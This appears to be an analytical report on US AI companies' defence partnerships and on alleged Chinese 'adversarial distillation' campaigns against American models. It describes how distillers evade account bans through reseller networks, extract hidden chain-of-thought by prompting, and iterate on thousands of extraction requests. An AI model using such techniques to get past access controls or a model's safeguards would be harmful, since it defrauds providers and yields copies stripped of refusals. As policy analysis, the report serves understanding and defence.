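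Whether Chinese spies have already penetrated every AI company gets more attention than it deserves. The answer affects how quickly the government should act, but if AI really will decide wars, spies will target the companies even if they have not done so yet. If AI will not decide wars, better company security and criminal prosecutions may be enough to deal with the spies.

Anthropic's requests in March 2025 were consistent with the argument for limited help from the government. Although Amodei believed that AI would bring military dominance, his company did not ask the government to take control.

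## 2024–2025: How AI companies took up national security work, and why

American intelligence and defence agencies already had access to Anthropic's Claude models when the company asked the White House for classified threat warnings and faster security clearances in March 2025. Over the previous 14 months, OpenAI and Meta had opened their models to military users, and Google had dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons. In summer 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts to four frontier AI companies. The companies explained most of these decisions publicly but rarely mentioned theft.

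### OpenAI drops its military ban

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote them without announcing the change, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new policies still barred customers from using its products to develop weapons or injure people, but no longer banned military work in general.

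OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules. It cited a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to create tools to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. Verdict quoted a spokesperson as saying that the old ban had left it unclear whether OpenAI could do such work.

The DARPA project was security work, but it protected other people's software rather than OpenAI's secrets. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI removed the whole ban instead of adding an exception for cyber defence. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new wording seemed to let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not directly help develop weapons.

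The Pentagon had apparently already found a way around the ban. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* cites a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the department experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023 through Microsoft's cloud service, which had its own terms of use. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year but did not say when the Pentagon gained access. Microsoft was a major defence contractor and had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so OpenAI had an indirect commercial link to the armed forces before it changed its policy.

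### A former NSA director joins the board

On June 13, 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board. He was a retired general who had led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's operations in cyberspace. OpenAI (2024) said he would first join the board's Safety and Security Committee, and listed the supercomputers that train its models, its "sensitive model weights" and its customers' data among the things it had to protect. No other step that an AI company took towards the national security agencies in 2024 and 2025 was so clearly explained as protection.

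OpenAI also hoped Nakasone would help it understand how AI could detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. Such detection would serve the public, and OpenAI could also sell it.

After OpenAI put a former NSA director on its board, Edward Snowden, who had leaked NSA documents in 2013, told people never to trust the company or its products again. In a post that Roytburg (2024) quoted, he wrote that there was "only one reason" for such an appointment. He offered no evidence that the agency had gained access to OpenAI's data. But his leaks had shown that the NSA could advise a company on security while tapping its cables, so users had some reason to worry.

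### Three deals in five weeks

By October 2024, OpenAI was promoting its products to the armed forces and security agencies, as Lazzaro reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). On October 24, President Biden issued the first National Security Memorandum on AI, which encouraged government agencies to use AI to stay ahead of foreign adversaries, according to The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach*.

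OpenAI responded the same day with a post on its approach to national security. The company argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that the technology could help them protect people and deter adversaries (OpenAI, 2024). It suggested that the government use its models for logistics, translation and studying civilian harm, and said its product policy and national security teams reviewed each proposed use. The post did not mention the SweetSpecter phishing campaign against OpenAI's staff, which the company had disclosed that month.

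Meta followed in early November, when Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, announced that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. According to Clegg's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Oracle was using Llama to help technicians repair aircraft, while Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses. Clegg mainly argued that China and other competitors were building open models, and that the world should adopt an American standard instead.

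On November 7 Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud division and Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software to governments. Intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software to look for patterns in large collections of data and review documents. The system had the Defense Department's Impact Level 6 accreditation, which allows a cloud service to hold secret information. In the announcement, Business Wire's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships cited better intelligence analysis and greater efficiency.

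Anthropic's terms already permitted "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" and warnings of possible military activity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and Palantir bring AI model Claude to US defense sector*.

On December 4, 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone attacks so that the models could help soldiers detect, assess and respond to attacks in time. They justified the work by citing the race with China and the danger of America losing its technological edge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the partnership would help protect American military personnel, according to the release published by ASDNews, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024).

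### Google's pledge and the Pentagon's contracts

In 2018, after the dispute over Project Maven, Google promised not to pursue AI for weapons "or other technologies whose principal purpose" was to injure people (Computer Weekly, *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*). On February 4, 2025, Google removed that promise, along with one about surveillance.

Google announced the change in its post *Responsible AI*, citing a "global competition" for leadership in AI. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security. In the same post, Google announced new recommendations on where it most needed to guard against exfiltration, but it presented the two changes separately and did not give theft as a reason for dropping the pledge.

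On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI had already announced its contract in June. The office wanted the companies to develop agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for combat, intelligence and office work.

Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement under which it would build prototypes, some adapted to the department's own data, and help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. The company's head of public sector said its first federal deployments had begun more than a year earlier, some months before the Palantir deal.

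That August, Anthropic (2025) set up an advisory council on national security and the public sector. The 11 members included two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA, a former acting defence secretary and Dave Luber, who had been the NSA's director of cybersecurity. Anthropic wanted them to help it find valuable government uses for its models, strengthen its public partnerships and develop industry standards. Luber knew a great deal about foreign hackers, but Anthropic did not list protecting its own models among the council's tasks.

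According to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas the same month as its global head of corporate security, to protect the company itself. He had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

### Staff objections

OpenAI employees began objecting to the Anduril partnership on internal forums the day the company announced it. They asked how OpenAI would stop Anduril from using the technology against aircraft with people on board, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which drew on messages the Washington Post had seen. One employee accused the company of playing down its work with a weapons manufacturer, while others supported the deal.

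OpenAI's leaders replied that the project covered only defensive systems, and that democratically elected governments needed the best technology because authoritarian states would develop military AI regardless. Some employees answered that the United States also supplied weapons to authoritarian allies. The question about crewed aircraft was reasonable, since the announcement had listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats to American forces. A system that can detect an incoming drone may also be useful against crewed aircraft, and shooting down a crewed aircraft kills the people inside, even if it is done in self-defence.

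Several Google employees posted memes expressing dismay on an internal message board, Langley reported in *Google employees respond after company drops its promise on AI weapons* (2025). One worker said many colleagues still believed the company should stay out of the "business of war", according to Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies*. The phrase came from the 2018 staff letter against Project Maven.

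Google gave up a contract after the 2018 protest, but neither OpenAI nor Google reversed its decision in 2024 and 2025. One possible reason is that employees had fewer other companies to move to, since most leading American AI companies were by then doing similar work. Opposition continued, and an OpenAI leader, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned in March 2026 over a later Pentagon agreement. OpenAI told NPR that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to a report carried by Michigan Public (2026).

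### What the government offered against spies

Biden's memorandum encouraged agencies to use AI. The White House said in its summary that foreign operations against the American AI industry would also become a top priority for intelligence collection, and that agencies would give AI developers timely information about hackers and spies. Biden told intelligence officials to identify the parts of the AI supply chain that foreign states could most plausibly disrupt or compromise.

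Companies could not provide these kinds of help for themselves. But Biden left office three months later, and by March 2025 Anthropic was asking the new administration for much the same help. Perhaps the promised channels were not working yet, or Anthropic feared that President Trump would abandon them.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the general aim. It recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with leading AI developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It also proposed a centre for sharing information about threats to AI systems, and security standards for data centres used by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Anthropic had asked for several similar measures in March.

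The best-documented results so far are agreements on model testing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models before release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Action Plan.

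Testing can help officials decide which models need the most protection, but it doesn't stop spies from stealing the weights. The department said the centre would also do research to "advance the state of AI security", which could equally mean preventing theft or making models harder to misuse. Agencies may also have given companies secret briefings. The courts' decision in the Google and NSA case showed how completely an agency can conceal such help, so the lack of public evidence does not mean that Biden's promises were not kept.

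### Whether attacks explain the change

If attacks led the companies to work with the government, that work should have followed attacks they knew about. It should have consisted largely of help with security, and the companies should have explained it that way. The companies most exposed to foreign spies should also have worked with the government most closely.

The order of events gives this account little support:

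| Company | Known attack, theft or leak | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forum breach, early 2023 | Dropped its military ban about a year later |
| OpenAI | Phishing campaign, public by May 2024 | Appointed Nakasone in June 2024 |
| Google | Linwei Ding's theft, discovered in December 2023 | Dropped its weapons pledge 14 months later |
| Meta | LLaMA leak, March 2023, with no known link to a state | Opened Llama to defence users 20 months later |
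| Anthropic | None publicly known | Announced the Palantir partnership in November 2024 |
| xAI | None publicly known | Received a Pentagon award in July 2025 |

Only Nakasone's appointment came soon after an attack that may have involved a state, and it is not clear that OpenAI knew about the phishing campaign when it chose him. Leopold Aschenbrenner published essays criticizing AI companies' security nine days before the announcement, so OpenAI may have wanted to reassure its critics as well as keep out hackers. But OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen a board member in nine days, which suggests that the essays affected the announcement more than the choice.

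Google quickly referred Ding to the FBI after discovering his theft, much as it had gone to the NSA within weeks of Operation Aurora in 2010. But neither response required Google to sell anything to the armed forces. Google kept its weapons pledge after it discovered the theft, and still kept it after Ding was indicted in March 2024.

The help the companies received also seems different from what a company worried about attacks would want. CDAO said its awards would teach the companies about national security needs, but did not mention protecting them. Anthropic described exchanges of technical insights, performance data and feedback, but did not mention staff vetting, warnings about foreign spies or access to trusted chip suppliers. The accredited system in the Palantir deal protects the government's secrets and any copy of Claude running there, but not the copies that Anthropic keeps elsewhere.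 The public terms mainly describe agreements to supply technology, although the full contracts may include more help with security, and working with an agency can lead to informal warnings.

Some of OpenAI's hiring fits better with the idea that AI companies were responding to state-sponsored attacks. The company gave Nakasone and Mahairas responsibilities for security, and both had spent years dealing with foreign intelligence services. Other recruits, such as Katrina Mulligan, had a different role. Mulligan joined OpenAI in 2024 after working for the US Army and the National Security Council. The Washington Times (2025) reported that she told a conference of military and intelligence officials that building AI safely meant "we have to partner with government". Her experience was useful for winning the government's trust, whether or not anyone was trying to steal OpenAI's models.

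When the companies gave reasons for military work, they talked about China, democracy and the safety of soldiers much more than about attacks on themselves. This is only moderate evidence that the attacks were not a major motive, because a company may keep quiet about an attack to avoid alarming customers. But OpenAI disclosed the phishing campaign and still did not connect it to its military work. In its 2026 principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI attributed its changed approach partly to "the global threat environment", which could include spying on AI companies, but also wars and terrorism.

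It is harder to say which companies were most exposed. Known attacks are a poor measure because a company with weak monitoring may have missed some. The value of what each company held is a better guide, but it doesn't separate OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all had models worth stealing. Meta is the most useful comparison because it let people download Llama's weights. It had much less reason to fear the theft of those weights than its competitors had to fear the theft of theirs, yet it still sought defence users. The Pentagon also gave xAI the same $200 million contract ceiling as Google, although Google had suffered a proven theft and xAI had no publicly known one.

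A weaker version of the claim is still plausible, because companies can respond to attacks they expect as well as to attacks they have suffered. Dario Amodei was sure that people were trying to steal Anthropic's secrets, and that belief can explain why his company asked for clearances and warnings. It does not explain why Anthropic began selling Claude to the government, since a company can report threats and ask for briefings without being a supplier.

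### Money, policy and politics

Revenue explains the sales more directly. OpenAI was promoting its products to the military before it announced the Anduril deal, and Anthropic had its head of sales comment on the work with Palantir. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that companies familiar with the government's complicated contracting rules had an advantage as agencies rushed to adopt AI. Palantir and Amazon already had the accreditation, so Anthropic could reach classified customers without building an accredited system itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the advisory council as a way to secure a place in a well-funded market.

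The sums were modest, however. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each award but did not guarantee that amount, which equals about 1.5 per cent of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. The companies may still have had a commercial motive, since a company may accept little money now to win larger contracts later, and being trusted with government secrets can help it sell to banks and hospitals. But the awards were not these companies' main source of income, and government sales remained a small share of Anthropic's revenue.

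Meta had a different commercial interest, since it earned little directly from Llama but wanted governments and businesses to accept open models. Fortune (2024) counted 13 uses of "open source" in Clegg's post and linked them to a dispute over whether Llama deserved the label. Two organisations that promote open-source software had just published definitions that Llama did not meet, partly because Meta withheld information about its training data. If the armed forces relied on Llama, Meta could more easily argue that open models made the country safer, and lawmakers would find it harder to restrict them. Clegg did not state this motive, but it fits his argument better than fear of theft does.

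Policy on chips and data centres gave other companies a reason to use the language of national security. In its October 2024 post, OpenAI agreed with the White House that more chips, electricity and data centres were essential to American leadership. Its security paper for OpenAI for Countries, a programme for working with foreign governments, listed three aims: keeping the technological lead, promoting American-built AI abroad and keeping the most advanced AI infrastructure in the United States. All three would help OpenAI as well as the country. Anthropic supported tighter chip export controls, which would slow its Chinese competitors. This does not show that either company took military work in exchange for these policies, and both could have lobbied without it.

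The companies' stated belief that democracies should lead in AI plausibly explains some of their national security work. Amodei argued at length that AI would decide which countries had military power, and someone who believes that has a reason to supply a democratic government even at a loss. The belief is also convenient, because it lets a company sell to the armed forces with a clear conscience. Between October 2024 and July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave almost the same justification, although they had different customers and had suffered different attacks. They may have shared a conviction, or they may have learned which argument worked in Washington. Their statements from those months aren't enough to tell which, because no company had to give up much by making them.

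Political pressure is most plausible in Google's case. Google removed its pledge about two weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Trump's inauguration, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out. The new president could influence Google's contracts and regulators, so the company had good reason to avoid looking reluctant to help the armed forces. But no public evidence shows that the administration asked for the change, and several competitors had already taken military work.

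The new president came too late to have caused those competitors' decisions. OpenAI dropped its ban ten months before the 2024 election. Meta announced its decision no later than election day, and agencies could already use Claude through Palantir when Anthropic announced the partnership two days after the vote. Less than two weeks before Meta's announcement, Biden's memorandum had told agencies to adopt the technology. Both administrations wanted it, and by July 2025 their demand had led to contracts for companies that had been attacked and for companies with no known attack.

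## 2025–2026: Copying models by querying them

In January 2025, six months before the Pentagon awarded those contracts, American officials began accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying OpenAI's models. They suspected adversarial distillation, which doesn't require breaking into a company's systems. It means training a model on the answers of another company's model against that company's terms, usually through disguised or fraudulent accounts. By September 2026, the US government and American AI companies had accused eight Chinese companies of adversarial distillation, and Anthropic alone had counted more than 200 million exchanges with its Claude models.

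### How distillation works

A company that wants to copy a skill from a stronger model first writes prompts that require the skill, such as thousands of programs with bugs to fix. It sends the prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and keeps the good answers. It then trains its own model, the student, until the student gives similar answers to the same prompts. If the examples are varied enough, the student also gets better at problems that weren't in the examples.

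*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes other ways to use a teacher model. The teacher can remove errors and duplicates from training data that the student's maker already has. It can also grade the student's attempts at hard problems, so that training rewards the methods that worked. Some answers, such as sums, are easy to check, but judging whether a large program still works after being translated into another programming language takes a very capable model.

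Distillers also want the teacher's chain of thought, its step-by-step working before the final answer, because it shows the student how to reach an answer. American companies usually hide this working or show only a summary. A distiller can try to recover it by asking the teacher to explain the reasoning behind a finished answer, criticise another model's reasoning or describe how it grades. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, honest users make the same requests, so a single prompt rarely reveals the user's purpose.

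Distillation works best for skills that a model displays in its answers, such as coding, mathematics and using software tools. The student model learns only what the prompts bring out, and its maker still needs a good base model and enough chips to train it. Safeguards transfer badly because a student trained on thousands of coding answers may see very few refusals, so it can learn to write code without learning which requests to refuse. Its maker has to build any safeguards separately.

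Unlike someone who steals model weights, a distiller has to pay for this training but doesn't need to get past the defences that protect the weights.

Much distillation is legitimate. AI companies distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells customers tools for doing the same with its models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. Distillation is adversarial when it is done without permission, usually with deception, though the training itself may be identical to that in legitimate cases.

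### How Chinese companies get access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so buyers there go through resellers, which many call "transfer stations". *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes how these resellers register accounts in bulk and supply foreign phone numbers and payment cards. When an American company asks for proof of identity, the resellers forge documents or send agents to poorer countries to recruit people to complete the check in person.

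Most of the resellers' customers are people such as students, professors, programmers and hobbyists rather than distillers, and they pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits and split one subscription among several users. Some also sell records of their customers' conversations to AI companies as training data, so a distiller can train on Claude's answers without querying Claude itself.

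American companies find these networks hard to shut down. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. CNAS found that CloseAI, a large reseller, listed the cost of bans among its normal operating expenses.

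Distillers can't be sure which model they are buying answers from, however. Uren notes that some resellers charge for a leading model but secretly send requests to a cheaper one. A company that bought those answers would be training its own model to imitate the cheaper model.

### From suspicion to accusation, 2025 to February 2026

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Neither claim established how much of that data went into R1.

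More detailed accusations came in February 2026. OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect the outputs of OpenAI's models automatically, and had used disguised third-party services to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract its Gemini model's reasoning, but did not name the companies responsible.

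On February 23, the day the Frontier Model Forum published its brief, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity.

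Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched data from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and checked the timing against the company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

That is fairly good evidence of who sent the requests, especially where several clues point to the same company. But Anthropic didn't publish the account records behind its conclusions, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

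### Washington responds, April to September 2026

In mid-April a House committee published an investigation into how China obtains American chips and AI. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that the committee examined two freely available programs that relay requests to American models. Other programmers had copied and modified these programs about 11,000 times. The committee named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two leading universities among the customers of services that use this kind of software. Some of those names may come from the sellers' own claims, since CloseAI, one of the sellers, lists the same three companies as clients in its marketing.

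On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mainly Chinese entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The government would share intelligence with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices and explore ways to punish those responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

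Kratsios wrote that the copied models only appeared to match American ones on selected tests, and that companies building on them should have little confidence in their reliability.

The most detailed government account came on September 8, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

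SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the models each company allegedly copied. The claims need careful reading, as the DeepSeek list shows. The agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to the training of V3 and R1, which it released in December 2024 and January 2025, but most of the American models on the list came out later, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. These later models could have contributed to updated versions of V3 and R1, but not to the originals that caused the alarm.

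Some of the evidence also came from the companies. The agencies cited MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts, which Anthropic had described in February. The NSA may have confirmed these details from its own intelligence, but the overlap isn't evidence of two independent discoveries.

The agencies said Moonshot used answers from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top publicly available model at the time, to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and its own account of Moonshot, published two days later, mainly mentions Opus models.

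### China's reply

In April the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "groundless" and an attack on the progress of China's AI industry, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. The embassy repeated this argument in September. On September 9 the Ministry of Commerce said that the claims lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a common, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

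The American agencies accept that the technique is common and legitimate, so the ministry's point doesn't address the more specific allegation that Chinese companies used false identities to get around access rules. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

### Anthropic's September count

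On September 10, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns. Five of them also appeared in the government's advisory. Anthropic added Xiaomi and SenseTime but did not mention StepFun. The report also described Russia-linked hackers using Claude.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
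|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May–July 2026 | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May–July 2026 | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |
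| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | none given | none |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | none given | none |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models. It also used Claude to help build its training systems. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group.

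Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to lawmakers, but with much lower numbers. According to Uren, the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. If both counts used the same method, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from June 6 to the end of July. That is possible, since Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million. Anthropic may also have later found traffic from the earlier weeks that it had missed.

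Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek, besides sending their own prompts, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

Xiaomi used its own model to answer customers, then replayed their conversations through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to collect material for this. SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company that had no visible connection to MiniMax.

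The totals therefore combine different kinds of use. Some exchanges gave a Chinese company new training data, while others cleaned data it already had, served a customer or helped an engineer write code. The 151 million exchanges measure Alibaba's unauthorised use of Claude, and perhaps only some of them ended up in Qwen's training data.

### What the numbers amount to

At its peak, Alibaba's traffic came to about 860 exchanges a day for each of 3,500 accounts, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. That is more than a person would type, but a programmer's automated coding tools could send as many. The volume looks suspicious mainly because thousands of accounts behaved alike.

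The cost was low for what Alibaba may have gained. At an assumed 1,000 output tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens, 151 million exchanges would cost about $3.8 million. The discounts Uren describes would cut that to between $400,000 and $1.1 million.

The exchanges may have been much longer, though. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. At that length, Alibaba's exchanges would cost $35 million to $94 million at the full price. Those figures are probably too high, because companies charge less for the text a customer sends than for the model's reply. Even $94 million is well below the hundreds of millions of dollars that CNAS gives as the cost of a large training run.

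The agencies also said DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3's final training run was misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

But buying answers would have added little to the cost. The 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges in the February report would have cost less than $100,000, even at Lambert's upper estimate of their length. The agencies' objection makes more sense if it refers to what American companies spent building the models that produced the answers.

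### How much of China's progress it explains

Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese companies' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. No independent study has measured how large that part is. A direct test would require training a Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. According to CNAS, outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and the two training runs would be extremely expensive.

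The research institute Epoch AI ran a more limited test on publicly available distilled models and found that distillation meaningfully improved their scores on particular benchmarks. This is evidence that the technique works, but gains on a few benchmarks don't show how much it has advanced a whole industry.

CNAS infers from the companies' behaviour that the gains are large, arguing that skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market would hardly keep spending money and effort on something useless. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who said Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts". The inference is reasonable, but it shows only that the companies expect distillation to be worth its price, which is so low that a modest benefit would be enough.

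The token counts are less decisive than they look. CNAS compares Lambert's estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to train R1. It says that even a third of the February total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be about 8 to 21 times larger. DeepSeek's actual share was also far smaller than a third. Its 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

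*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) made a similar point in July, noting that DeepSeek had some of China's strongest models despite far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks, which weakens the argument for DeepSeek's future models but not for those it released before that count. DeepSeek may also have distilled other American models, however.

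Comparing Chinese and American models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding than in abstract puzzles, which would make sense if coding is easier to distil. But CNAS accepts that the pattern would look the same if Chinese companies had simply put more effort into coding because it earns money. The average gap of about seven months since 2023 doesn't help much either, because it can't show whether the gap narrowed once the campaigns began.

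Distillation probably gave Chinese companies cheaper and better training data, especially for reasoning and coding, but the evidence does not show that they needed it to build competitive models. DeepSeek's engineering was original enough for Amodei to praise it, and anyone who distils a model still has to do much of the work of training one.

### Whether it is theft

The bill before Congress is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, but whether distillation is theft is disputed. Sokhansanj argues that distillation copies neither the model's code nor its weights, and that nobody holds copyright in machine-written text that lacks enough human authorship. Patent law is also a poor fit, because someone can copy a model's answers without using a patented method.

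Trade secret law offers a better argument. It protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, while Claude gives ordinary answers to anyone with an account. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a US appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over mass copying of public insurance quotes, but that case concerned a private database and allegations of copied software code.

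Sokhansanj accepted in July that the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, though he saw no evidence of this. In September Anthropic reported that several companies had tricked Claude into revealing such reasoning. One company tested over 12,000 requests with different techniques, most of which failed, then used the successful ones on a larger scale. If a court accepted this account, Anthropic would have a stronger trade secret claim than Sokhansanj thought, but the court would still have to decide whether text that Claude wrote on request was secret.

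The clearest legal problem is how the companies got access. Breaking a website's terms is not normally a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in 2021, holding in *Van Buren v. United States* that a person does not violate it by misusing information they are allowed to see. Using false identities to return after a ban is more serious. An appeals court has upheld convictions under the same law for using other people's credentials to get past a login on a public website.

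Resellers who use stolen payment cards or customers' stolen access keys are committing theft in the ordinary sense, but the immediate victims are the cardholders and customers. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials could also be wire fraud. Prosecutors would need to show who was responsible, and Just Security points out that American courts could do little about defendants in China.

The copying is best described as a breach of terms of service that often involved fraud. It may also have included theft of trade secrets where distillers extracted hidden reasoning. The companies' reports and the government's advisory are accusations, which carry less weight than an indictment or a conviction.

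### Whether the Chinese state directs it

The three agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than state sponsorship. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of government direction or coordination. CyberScoop writes that China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but don't direct it. But the House report called it "state-adjacent, and strategically directed", though the published extracts don't identify who directed it.

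The three companies in Anthropic's February report used such similar methods that CNAS suggests they may have coordinated their campaigns. A simpler explanation is that they bought access from the same resellers, which would make their methods look alike without any coordination. Anthropic later found that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The Chinese state could also learn from the traffic even if it didn't order the queries. According to CNAS, some resellers send requests over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which Chinese law requires to cooperate with the security services. Those services may therefore be able to read the requests, but the routing doesn't show that they have.

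Some of Anthropic's evidence suggests that the state did not closely control these campaigns. Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude a request from someone Anthropic believes was connected with the Chinese armed forces. The request contained surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military buildings. DeepSeek forwarded work on a police system and data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry, including passwords for a government database. An intelligence service running these campaigns would have strong reason not to send such material to an American company.

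The same cases do show Chinese officials and soldiers using Chinese models, so capabilities copied for commercial reasons can later reach the state. Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The Chinese government could have benefited from the copying and tolerated it without directing it. On the public evidence, companies ran these campaigns and the government probably knew about them.

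### Whether American companies can complain

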